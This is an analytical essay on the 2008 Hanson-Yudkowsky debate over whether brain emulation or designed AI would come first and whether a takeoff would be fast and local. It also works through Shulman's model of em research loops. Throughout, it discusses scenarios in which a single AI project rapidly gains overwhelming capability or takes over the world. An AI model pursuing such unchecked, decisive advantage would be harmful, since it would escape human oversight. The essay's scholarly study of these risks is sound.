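# Brain emulation or designed AI: the 2008 dispute over the first route to machine intelligence

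## Two routes to machine intelligence and the 2008 debate about them

People have proposed two main ways of getting a computer to think as well as a human. One is to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which researchers call whole brain emulation. The other is designed AI, which is software built from algorithms without copying any particular person's brain. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about which would come first. They argued harder about what would follow, and above all about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts with a selection of the comments.

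### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest early account of emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They describe scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces only some of the original's properties and may match only its outward results, whereas an emulation reproduces all the relevant properties, including the internal chain of causes that produces the behaviour.

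Brain emulation has three stages: scanning, interpretation and simulation. In the first, technicians fix the brain tissue chemically, cut it into pieces and image every piece. The resolution must be very fine because the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry signals out of a neuron) can measure 50 nanometres or less. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly settled on 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second stage, software cleans up the images, traces the cells, finds the synapses where they connect, and estimates the values needed to model each part. In the third, a computer runs the models of all the parts together, along with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

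Brain emulation requires little understanding of how a mind works. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes state. They don't need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised the way it is. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already compared the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as he knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom add that some functional understanding is still necessary, because people need theories to judge which data matter and whether the model is running properly.

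Emulation also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, smaller features stop mattering to the behaviour of the whole. Computers have this property, so someone emulating an old machine can track its bits and ignore the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without following the small-scale motion too. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this respect. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people guessed that the cut-off lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, though two thought a model might at first have to go down to protein complexes. The poll shows little more than roughly where the uncertainty lay in 2007.

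Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. A model might produce brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep, the full range of behaviour typical of the species, or the behaviour of one recognisable individual with most of his or her memories and skills. Beyond these, Sandberg and Bostrom list an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing a normal human job, but they don't examine that level, which is the one an economist such as Hanson cares about. Hanson calls a working emulation of a person an "em". In his 2008 posts he mostly wrote "bot". He suggested "ems" as a replacement in the comments, and Yudkowsky accepted it but wondered what had been wrong with "uploads".

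### Designing a mind

On page 25 of the debate book, Hanson describes the other route as direct hand-coding, "based on a few big and lots of little insights". A mind's architecture is its general design, and its mental content is the knowledge and skills it holds. An emulation copies both from the person scanned. The builders of a designed AI have to devise an architecture and then supply the content, by writing knowledge in or by having the system learn.

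So designed AI seems to require much more understanding than emulation. Yudkowsky argued that people underrate the brain's powerful algorithms because introspection cannot reveal them. When earlier programmers typed facts into a computer without those algorithms, he thought, they got "only a tape recorder playing back human words" (page 241). He did not think a designer had to imitate neurons, since planes fly without flapping their wings. But planes still have to produce lift, and a designer still has to find algorithms that do the same work as the brain's. In his view, this is a good deal harder than transcribing existing algorithms, if transcription is possible at all. He classed emulations as modified humans, with human advantages and failings, and not as a kind of AI (page 97).

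The two routes overlap somewhat. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to contribute to neuromorphic engineering, in which designers borrow some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular brain.

Hanson later split the designed route in two. In a May 2015 research proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, he listed three kinds of AI that might first reach human-level ability: emulations, a "dramatic breakthrough in mind design architecture", and a relatively steady accumulation of software tools. In the third case, people keep writing programs and packages much as they always have, with costs and benefits like those of past software, until the stock of tools covers what human minds can do. Hanson had sketched the idea behind this in 2010, when he compared a mind to a city, whose value comes mostly from getting many details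 right.

In the George Mason University proposal, Hanson reasoned that a transition to ems would be jerky and disruptive because a half-finished emulation is worth little. The accumulation route ought to make the transition easier to forecast, because software that falls short of human ability is worth a lot and sells throughout its development.

### Takeoff and locality

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The older term "intelligence explosion" refers to the idea behind many takeoff scenarios, that a smart enough machine could make itself smarter still. Yudkowsky credited it to the statistician I. J. Good. A takeoff is local if one project or system gains a decisive lead. Alternatively, the gains spread through an economy in which many projects trade with, copy and leak to one another, and none gets far ahead.

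Yudkowsky defined "foom", the debate's word for the extreme case, in a post of 1 December 2008 (page 235 of the book). He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to quickly develop technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. He ruled out a weaker reading in which the system is highly intelligent but has no means of acting on the physical world.

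Speed and locality are separate claims, and Yudkowsky noted that while most critics objected to the first, Hanson objected to the second. Hanson doubted that one team or one machine would control the change, but he expected growth that most economists would find wild. He saw the history of growth as a short series of modes (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), each much faster than the one before. On page 22 Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's forecast that the change to the next mode would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

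The route matters for locality because the two men pictured the work differently. If progress depends on a few deep insights, one group might have them first and pull far ahead. If it takes thousands of small improvements by many people, as Hanson expected of emulation, a long lead is hard to keep. The link is loose, though, because several factors that Hanson lists as letting one competitor dominate (pages 12 to 14) are not specific to brains or code. They include how much quality depends on a few crucial choices, but also how fast information leaks, how many competitors there are, and whether they depend on one another for inputs.

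### The debate, from 1994 to 2016

Hanson had held a version of his position since at least 1994, when the magazine *Extropy* published his *If Uploads Come First*. He supposed that AI might prove to be one of the hardest design tasks people ever confront, and asked what would happen if computers matched the brain's power, and neuroscientists could model its small units, before anyone could program human-level intelligence. He took part in the Oxford workshop of May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap the following year.

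Hanson and Yudkowsky first exchanged views on the subject in June 2008, and their main exchange began in November. On 12 November Hanson asked readers what it would take to convince them that an imaginary company, UberTool, could improve its own tools in private until it was able to "take over the world". On 18 November he summarised where he and Yudkowsky agreed and differed. On 22 November he posted "Emulations Go Foom", which described how he thought ems would enter the economy. The posts continued into December.

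Carl Shulman wrote "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" (chapter 16 of the book), which is often misattributed to Yudkowsky. It was a guest post, published the same day as Hanson's. Yudkowsky's post is "Hard Takeoff" (chapter 35). The mistake matters because Shulman was the one who argued that emulation could itself produce a local takeoff. Yudkowsky commented that Shulman had "said much of what needed saying", but his own first reaction to Hanson's scenario had been that ems are people in silicon instead of carbon, and that a world of them is "just more of the same but faster" (page 98). He changed his view only because Hanson also expected engineers to make ems cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought anyone who could do that without driving the ems insane could also upgrade them.

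Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong, the community site that hosts Yudkowsky's side of the exchange. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala to write a summary, and in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the whole collection. Its last chapter, which starts on page 562, is a technical paper Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, so it shows his views five years after the posts. Hanson spent much of the following period on *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an em society. He had a 260-page draft when he wrote the George Mason University proposal in May 2015, and Oxford University Press was due to publish the book by the spring of 2016.

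### How sure each man was

Hanson and Yudkowsky were less sure about the route than their reputations suggest. On page 26 Hanson wrote that they "disagree modestly" about the relative chances. He thought emulation was more likely to succeed first, and Yudkowsky thought direct coding was. Hanson gave no probability for either. By his summary, they both considered both approaches feasible and thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to appear within a century. He wrote that trend projections suggested emulation would take two to six decades, which would mean it arrived between about 2028 and 2068. Most old AI researchers thought success at direct coding was many decades off, so he guessed that emulation would succeed first.

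Hanson and Yudkowsky differed widely over foom. Hanson saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky objected only to getting too much credit for the idea. Two weeks later, when he defined foom, he used the word "likely", which sounds like much more than 10 percent, though that sentence does not say the change would come without warning.

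Hanson's em scenario was a worked example, like the 1994 essay, and should not be read as a measure of his confidence either. He called it the AI scenario he understood best (page 88). When commenters attacked it, he replied that it assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence, and that comparing its likelihood with that of other scenarios would take other posts (page 99).

Yudkowsky declined to put a date on designed AI. In November 2008 he explained that he had once extrapolated computer power to predict when human-equivalent hardware would arrive, but had come to think this was silly and had since made only qualitative predictions (page 19). Hanson nonetheless read him as expecting hand-coded AI within a few decades. Yudkowsky's often-quoted refusal, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!", is on page 682 and so dates from 2013. Even then he had a rough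 estimate, since he mentioned on the same page that he and Shulman were trying to work out why his median date for AI was forty-five years earlier than Shulman's, with very broad ranges on both sides.

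## Arguments over which route would come first

Hanson guessed that emulation would come first because he expected it to take two to six decades and hand-written AI to take longer. He explained the two estimates in separate posts in late 2008 and returned to them when he debated Yudkowsky at Jane Street in 2011. Yudkowsky expected designed AI first, but when he listed his positions on 11 December 2008, he deliberately left out the justifications (page 402). Most of his reasoning therefore comes from comments under Hanson's posts and from the 2011 transcript.

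### The case for emulation first

Across the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson's argument comes to roughly this:

1. An emulation copies a working mind, so its builders don't need a theory of how minds work.
2. They need only good enough scanners, good enough models of brain cells and cheap enough computers.
3. Existing trends suggest that all of these will be ready within two to six decades.
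4. A human-level mind consists mostly of content, and a handful of clever design ideas cannot replace it.
5. People who design AI have to gather that content some other way, and so far they have made slow progress.
6. Emulation will therefore probably come first.

Trend projection works better for some parts of brain emulation than for others. The price of computing power has followed a steady trend for decades, and engineers can plot the speed and resolution of scanners. Cell modelling is harder to project because researchers must discover which features of a neuron matter and then reproduce them, and nobody can predict from price trends when they will do so. Hanson more or less conceded this in 2011, when he said it was "just more uncertain when modeling gets done" (page 470). He also thought computing would probably still be expensive when the other parts were ready (page 463).

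If computing power is the last piece needed for brain emulation to arrive, a forecaster can follow the computing trend and reasonably estimate two to six decades. If cell modelling arrives last, the trend gives only the earliest possible date. The question can be at least partly settled once computers big enough to run a brain model are affordable, by seeing whether neuroscientists have a model worth running. People will still argue about how big the computers need to be, since nobody knows what level of detail a faithful emulation requires.

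The other half of the argument is that AI needs content. Hanson used the word for facts, such as the capital of France, and for anything else that helps a mind direct its attention well (page 342). In 2011 he extended his comparison of minds with cities. He predicted that if someone cleared a patch of desert and built a city with better roads, pipes and subways than New York's, few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for the many people in it doing many specific things (page 446). Later in the same debate he said that employees earn their pay largely by having learned a particular job (page 480).

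Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights about architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together make it about a million times as effective. He thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world (page 355). He was arguing against a sudden local takeoff, but his doubt about architectural insights also bears on which route would come first. If powerful insights are rare, designed AI has to advance by accumulating content, which is slow.

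Hanson's evidence that insights are rare was mostly personal. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" in systems that were short of content (page 355). He said in 2011 that older people in the field tend to look at a new model and remember an earlier one with a different name (page 473). His account describes the AI of the 1980s and 1990s reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence of what the same concepts might do with far more data and computing power, which he had never seen anyone try.

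Hanson still expected emulation to come before AI even when his date for emulation moved later. *Book Review*, a long discussion of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarises his later view as that AI is too hard to arrive in time to matter and that ems will come in a century or so. Taken at face value, that is well beyond the range he gave in 2008. His argument depends on AI being slow, since emulation can slip by fifty years and still come first if AI slips further. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept everything he says about scanners and still expect AI first.

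The same review quotes Hanson's estimate that his book's analysis would usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent without assuming them. The figures loosely suggest he gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance, but both are lower bounds, so they don't establish the odds.

### Cyc and the content problem

The clearest clash over content was about Cyc, a project of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whom both men respected. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, including those it used to find better ones. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little to go further. For Cyc, he had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and he planned to continue until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.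 In a 1993 paper that Hanson quotes, Lenat and R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck in AI and everything else scaffolding (pages 227 to 228).

Hanson's post of 1 December 2008, "I Heart Cyc", defended Cyc, whose knowledge base he thought was spectacularly large and well integrated. He argued that since Yudkowsky had called Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, Yudkowsky ought to take seriously the lesson its author drew from it. But Cyc also made Hanson pessimistic about designed AI. After all that work, it held only a small fraction of what an ordinary person knows, so he saw little sign of human-level AI arriving soon (page 227).

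Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do (page 228). Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and to check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but would lose everything else. Hanson replied that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would wreck that person's conversation too (page 229). The comparison is fair for conversation, but the person could still cook dinner, and Hanson granted that conversation is a limited ability.

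Yudkowsky then compared Cyc with a chimpanzee, whose mind he considered enormously more sophisticated. A trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", he argued, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't learn. He wrote that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from, and that "surely we just don't know" (page 230).

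By 2011 Yudkowsky was treating Cyc's failure to take off as evidence against the theory behind it, which he called "incrementally more and more falsified" (page 474). Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge was required, so Cyc evidently did not have enough yet. That reply could explain away almost any disappointing result. Still, Cyc's failure is mainly evidence against typing knowledge in by hand, and a mind may need a vast amount of knowledge even if typing is a hopeless way to supply it.

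A few days after the Cyc post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture (page 341). Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't an example of that. Hanson replied that babies also inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky said he pictured AI much the same way, with less built in at the start. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mostly about how much a learner needs to start with.

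Hanson's final position was that any AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" (page 342). Scanning a brain is one way to do that, because it copies the person's knowledge too. The argument that emulation would come first requires scanning to be much the easiest way. In 2011 Yudkowsky proposed an easier one, in which an AI that can understand what it reads downloads what people have already written (pages 453 to 454). Of all Hanson's premises, this is the most vulnerable to later events, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human text. In 2008 Hanson also expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's (page 227), but the developers of the leading language models used text instead.

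### The case for designed AI first

Yudkowsky thought that designers mostly lacked ideas, and not very many of them. He held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights (page 406). In 2011 he said that probably about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality were missing, and definitely neither one nor a thousand (pages 444 to 445). He presented this estimate as an impression from reading the field's reference works.

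He argued for keeping the number small because the initial design of the brain can't be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90 percent of which he took to be junk, and its roughly thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He described the brain's initial design as smaller than the operating system Windows Vista (page 444).

The genome limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but by Yudkowsky's figures the limit is around 75 megabytes, and ten insights would fit into a tiny part of that. The rest could be thousands of small, useful details about what to notice and what to want, which is what Hanson thought babies inherit. The limit is consistent with a design of ten ideas or a hundred thousand.

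Yudkowsky's other reason came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human ones, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago, which is too little time for evolution to build much new machinery. Yet humans do science and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest change in architecture can matter more than any amount of content (pages 447 to 449). Hanson thought instead that the change allowed humans to pass on culture, and that they have been accumulating content ever since. He thought a group with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people with a civilisation behind them (page 449). Neither interpretation is a basis for estimating how soon programmers will find the equivalent change.

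Yudkowsky also thought a mind needed much less computing power than people supposed. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected the power of computers in 2008 and estimated how much would match a human brain. Yudkowsky said the projection was about right but suspected the brain estimate was too high. He guessed that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996 (pages 256 to 257). He reasoned that because neurons fire only about 100 times a second, the brain cannot carry out many steps one after another and must therefore use very wasteful methods. He added that his own estimate had "no real numbers behind it".

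If Yudkowsky was right, the hardware for designed AI already existed in 2008 and only the ideas were missing. An emulation reproduces the brain's own methods, including their inefficiencies, so it has to wait for computers powerful enough to run them. This difference was the most direct reason he offered for thinking designed AI could arrive first.

The desktop figure is very hard to test. It is for the least computing power a good design could run on, and the first design anyone finds may be a bad one, so an AI that fills a warehouse with chips would not refute it. A human-level mind running on an old desktop would confirm it, but by then the question of which route came first would be long settled. Hanson also objected to inferring too much from the brain's faults. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car (page 401).

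The case for designed AI coming first is weakest on timing. Even if about ten insights are missing and a desktop is enough, designed AI comes first only if somebody finds those insights before the scanners, cell models and computers for emulation are ready. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap when Hanson complained that the record of AI insights was not encouraging. He replied that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in reasonable time are "very different questions" (page 351).

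Yudkowsky had an answer to the poor record. He said in 2011 that people understand how hard it would be to build a star because they know what a star takes. They don't know what a mind takes, so building one feels impossibly hard, and the feeling may reflect confusion more than difficulty (pages 465 to 466). Alchemists found their work endlessly difficult until chemistry made it easier (page 349). Decades of slow progress by confused people may therefore predict little about progress once people understand the problem. This is a reasonable argument against extrapolating from the record, but by the same reasoning the record can't show that AI is near. That leaves Yudkowsky's feeling for how much of the puzzle people had already solved.

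### The whole-bird comparison

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to emulation appears in a comment on page 98, replying to Hanson. Hanson expected engineers to make ems much cheaper by trying many shortcuts and checking each time that the em was still sane. Yudkowsky objected to this step rather than to the em itself. He said that suggesting "a whole-bird emulation is one thing", but he thought it a much stronger claim that engineers could make the emulated bird hundreds or thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it flies.

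Hanson's main argument for emulation was that its builders would not need to understand the brain's software. But he agreed that an em costing more than any human wage would be of little direct use, so ems would have to become cheap before they changed the world. If making them cheap requires understanding that software well enough to rewrite it, the builders lose this advantage, and people with that understanding could write an AI from scratch.

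Hanson replied that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary, and that he thought Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap agreed with him (page 99). This is a good explanation for part of the savings. A team unsure which details matter will include too many, perhaps modelling the chemistry inside each cell when a simpler model of its electrical behaviour would do. They can then remove details one at a time and test whether the em still works, without knowing why it works.

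The savings from removing unnecessary detail depend on how much of it the first emulation contains, and Hanson's estimate of several orders of magnitude assumes there is a lot. Once that detail is gone, further savings require changing the brain's own methods, and Yudkowsky's objection to that seems right. Testing is also a weak point, because a short check would miss a shortcut that does its damage only after ten years of experience. Yudkowsky worried about ems who seem fine at first and then slowly go insane, all in the same way (page 97).

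The whole-bird comparison therefore weakens the claim that cheap ems would come before designed AI, but not the claim that an expensive em would. In 2008 neither man was careful about whether "first" meant the first em at any price or the first cheap one. The two can be years apart, and only cheap ems could do much of the world's work.

### AI that nobody understands

Yudkowsky did not champion AI research as it then was, though his bird comparison may suggest otherwise. In the opening of his post of 7 December 2008, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a man asks whether he uses neural networks, and Yudkowsky answers "emphatically not" (page 344). The man likes neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance of how a system works is a fact about the ignorant person and cannot be what makes the system work.

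He then listed five popular plans for building AI without understanding intelligence (pages 346 to 347). The first was to estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the best neural network algorithms available. The others were to wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet, load a computer with common-sense facts, copy a brain piece by piece, and evolve a mind by brute force. He granted that copying a brain and evolving a mind would eventually work, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He didn't commit himself on the supercomputer plan, which looks the most like what AI companies later did.

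The post combines a complaint about progress with one about safety. It argues that people who lack insight have no grounds for promising results and that their work will be difficult and tedious. It also argues that someone who doesn't know how an AI works can't predict what it will do. The safety complaint holds even if the one about progress is wrong. Four days later Yudkowsky wrote that the default outcome was a dangerous AI built "by researchers with shallow insights" (page 403). So he disliked opaque systems but thought that people who poorly understood their own work might well succeed anyway.

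Hanson doubted that a general learner trained on raw data could reach human level, because he thought it would have too little content. Yudkowsky doubted that people should build one, and preferred a design they could understand. Both men argued mainly about minds copied from brains and minds that their builders understood. They paid much less attention to systems that were neither, although nothing in either man's argument ruled them out.

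### Spillover from brain research to AI

Emulation research may help the designers of neuromorphic AI, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, before it produces a working emulation. If it helps enough, it could cause neuromorphic AI to reach human level first.

To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how neurons adjust their connections, how regions wire together, and how chemical signals affect learning. They will learn these things piecemeal, because small brains are easier to study than large ones, tissue near the surface is easier to record from than deep tissue, and fast electrical signals are easier to observe than slow changes in gene activity. An emulation needs nearly all the pieces that matter, but an AI designer may need only one good learning rule, which can go into a program that otherwise looks nothing like a brain. So the designer could have enough knowledge long before the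 emulator does.

The research behind an unfinished brain emulation may contain something useful to an AI designer, even if the emulation itself is worth little, as Hanson argued. In 2011 he compared emulation to a garbled alien signal, which would suddenly make sense to whoever cracked the code (pages 462 to 463).

A better objection is that the danger of emulation research teaching AI designers too much is hard to reconcile with Hanson's reason for expecting emulation to be quick, which was that copying a brain requires little understanding of it. If he was right, a laboratory could have complete scans and accurate cell models and still not know which features produce intelligence, so designers would have little to borrow. If brain research does yield usable principles along the way, designers could learn a lot from it, but emulation would then depend more on theory than its supporters hoped.

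The order in which scanning, cell modelling and computing arrive also matters. If cell modelling comes last, designers get little head start, because the useful knowledge arrives at about the same time as the first em. Hanson expected computing to come last, which would give neuroscientists scans and cell models some years before computers were big enough to run a whole brain. Designers could spend those years looking for methods in the data and running them on smaller computers. The spillover argument is therefore strongest on Hanson's own forecast, provided the data are intelligible.

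Emulation projects may also drift unintentionally towards designed AI. When researchers can't measure some property of a neuron, they can adjust the model automatically until it performs well, but the resulting part may not resemble the one in the brain. With enough of these adjustments, the model would be a capable machine but not a copy of a person. Outsiders could check how far this has happened by finding out whether the inventors of successful AI methods took them from detailed brain studies or worked them out independently.

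In 2011 Yudkowsky called the brain "a completely crap design" and said that nobody trying to build a better intelligence should want one that worked like it (page 470). His ally Shulman saw more value in brains, at least once they were running in a computer. He wrote that researchers could experiment on ems to learn exactly how human minds work, and use the results to write AI by hand (page 97).

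Shulman asked Hanson to imagine that he could complete a century of study in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether Hanson could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month, when the copies would do more than 80 million years of work in that time. If Shulman was right, emulation could arrive first but lead designed AI by only a few weeks.

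## How emulations would enter the world: Hanson's scenario and Shulman's reply

Shulman's scenario of a million copies doing research for a month depends on somebody already having cheap ems and the computers to run them. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, described how the world might reach that point and why he thought no project would then be far ahead of the others (pages 88 to 92). Shulman replied in the comments and in his own post the same day. They mostly agreed about the technology but disagreed about what its first owners would do with it.

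### From the first investors to a faster economy

Hanson started with investors, who would estimate their chances of building an em of a given quality and cost by a given date. They would compare that cost with human wages, because exclusive rights to an em cheaper than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson adjusted the comparison for speed, since an em running at ten times human speed does ten times the work.

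Hanson thought society might gain from a project with a 1 percent chance of success even if it cost a trillion dollars. But its investors would collect only a small part of that gain, and nobody able to direct a trillion dollars would believe the engineers, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. If success were worth, say, 5 trillion dollars, a 1 percent chance of it would be worth 50 billion, so the bet would make sense even if copycats took most of the profit. But if three dozen groups each had an independent 1 percent chance, there would be only about a 30 percent chance that any would succeed. That fits the next step in his scenario, in which most projects fail within a decade and later ones learn from their failures.

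Each project would make its emulation as faithful as it could afford, until it had one that people could talk to. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson doubted that this project would be much more than a year ahead. A longer lead would require its rivals to be using such different approaches that they had to retool before copying it, and he couldn't imagine that many ways to emulate a brain. News of a success would also bring the rivals enormous investment. He didn't compare this with any past technology, so the one-year figure is a guess, and much of the later dispute was about what a leader could do with a year's lead.

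Hanson expected the leader to spend the time mainly on cutting costs by trial and error. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested testing shortcuts systematically, by keeping one model at the highest possible resolution as a gold standard and finding out how far a simpler model can depart from it before the difference is noticeable. A developer using this method has to keep paying for the gold standard, however cheap the simpler model becomes.

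Sales would begin when an em cost much less than the wages in some profession whose members were available for scanning. Selling would risk more leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. He allowed months or years for regulators to approve ems, sellers to learn how to market them and workplaces to reorganise. The first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to reach much lower costs. By then success would depend on getting thousands of small production details right and on good relations with suppliers and regulators.

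Hanson granted that the leader might make many trillions more than its rivals, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he did not think anyone could take over the world unless there was already a strong world government or a powerful cartel. His main reason was that information leaks. Humans pulled far ahead of other animals because innovations could hardly cross from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who correctly saw early on that computer tools could help people build better ones, but whose team did not come to dominate the industry.

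Once ems were common, their owners would assign the fastest to urgent projects such as better computer chips, and the whole economy would settle into the doubling every week to month that Hanson had forecast. Econlib quotes him deriving that rate from the assumption that the next change speeds up growth as much as the last two did, between 60-fold and 250-fold. With today's doubling time of about 15 years, however, that assumption gives a doubling every three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition lasting roughly a decade in the next few centuries, followed by doubling every few months or faster. He extrapolated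 these figures from very few past transitions, so they are weak evidence about ems in particular.

Yudkowsky commented that any "sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity" (page 105). Hanson agreed and concluded that most fooms may be slow and need no special precautions, and that people who expect a dangerous one have to give positive reasons for expecting it.

### Shulman's research loop

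Shulman's argument starts when Hanson's leading project is ready to sell. By then an em, including an em engineer, costs less to run than the wage it can earn. In his post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman pointed out that the project can therefore run another copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire a person (page 108). The copy can study at high speed and then split into many copies that already know the subject. The project had been short of experts, but after this it is short only of computers.

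He defined three quantities:

- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of standard researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving em design.
- *h*, the hardware base, is the amount of computing the project has, which he treats as fixed in the short run.
- *e*, the efficiency, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on *s*, because research makes ems cheaper.

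At any moment *h* times *e* researchers are at work, and each adds one researcher-year per year. So the stock grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

More research allows each computer to run more researchers, and they do still more research.

Shulman thought that steady doubling would require a very specific function *e(s)*, and a different one for every value of *h*. With much less hardware than the function suited, he argued, progress would become very slow, and with ten times more it would explode immediately (page 109). His equation doesn't quite support this. If time is measured by the amount of hardware used, with T = h · t, the equation becomes ds/dT = e(s), which doesn't contain *h*. Ten times the hardware therefore produces the same history ten times faster, and the amount of hardware doesn't affect whether growth doubles steadily or peters out.

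Whether growth explodes therefore depends on *e(s)*. If adding 1 percent to the stock of research raises efficiency by more than 1 percent, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it raises efficiency by exactly 1 percent, every doubling takes the same time, and if it raises efficiency by less than that, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### What the loop would do with numbers in it

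Neither man put numbers into the equation, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a project has spent 10,000 researcher-years on its em (a thousand people for a decade) and has enough hardware to run 1 million emulated researchers on the day they take over the work.

The project starts by adding a million researcher-years a year to a stock of 10,000, so if efficiency grows in proportion to *s*, ds/dt = 100s. The doubling time is (ln 2)/100, or 0.0069 years, which is about 2.5 days. Efficiency doubles at the same pace, so after ten doublings, in less than a month, ems cost about a thousandth of what they did at the start.

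If efficiency grows as the square root of *s*, then ds/dt = 10,000√s, so √s = 100 + 5,000t. The square root of the stock starts at 100 and reaches 5,100 after a year, so efficiency rises 51-fold. The first doubling takes about a week, but the doubling from 51-fold to 102-fold takes another year.

With hardware for only 1,000 emulated researchers, everything takes a thousand times as long.

| How efficiency grows | Hardware for 1 million researchers | Hardware for 1,000 researchers |
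|---|---|---|
| As the square root of *s* | 51-fold in a year | 5 percent in a year, 51-fold in 1,000 years |
| In proportion to *s* | Doubles every 2.5 days | Doubles every 6.9 years |
| As the square of *s* | Becomes infinite after 3.7 days | Becomes infinite after 10 years |

The last row means that growth accelerates until it reaches some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the physics of computers, not that anything becomes infinite.

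Shulman was therefore wrong about the shape of the curve but right that hardware matters, because a lead over rivals is measured in calendar time. A leader with a year's head start and hardware for 1,000 ems gains 5 or 10 percent in the two milder cases. Its thousand human engineers, if they stay on, contribute about as much as the ems do. A leader with hardware for a million ems gains at least 51-fold in every case in the table.

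Nobody knows what *e(s)* looks like. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of easy savings and then much harder work, so the curve would climb steeply and then flatten. Such a curve could still allow a fast takeoff. If efficiency rose in proportion to research until it was a thousand times higher and then stopped, the project with hardware for a million would finish in 25 days. On the square-root curve, the same improvement would take 20 years. The speed also depends on how many of the easy savings are left, because the project has to use some of them to get the em's cost below a wage.

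The equation also treats a million researchers working for a year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. Shulman later gave a talk with Sandberg that cast doubt on this. Sandberg (2010) wrote in his account of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten. Some steps have to wait for others. Em researchers avoid part of this problem, since a project can use its hardware to run fewer of them faster, but they can't speed up an experiment on living tissue.

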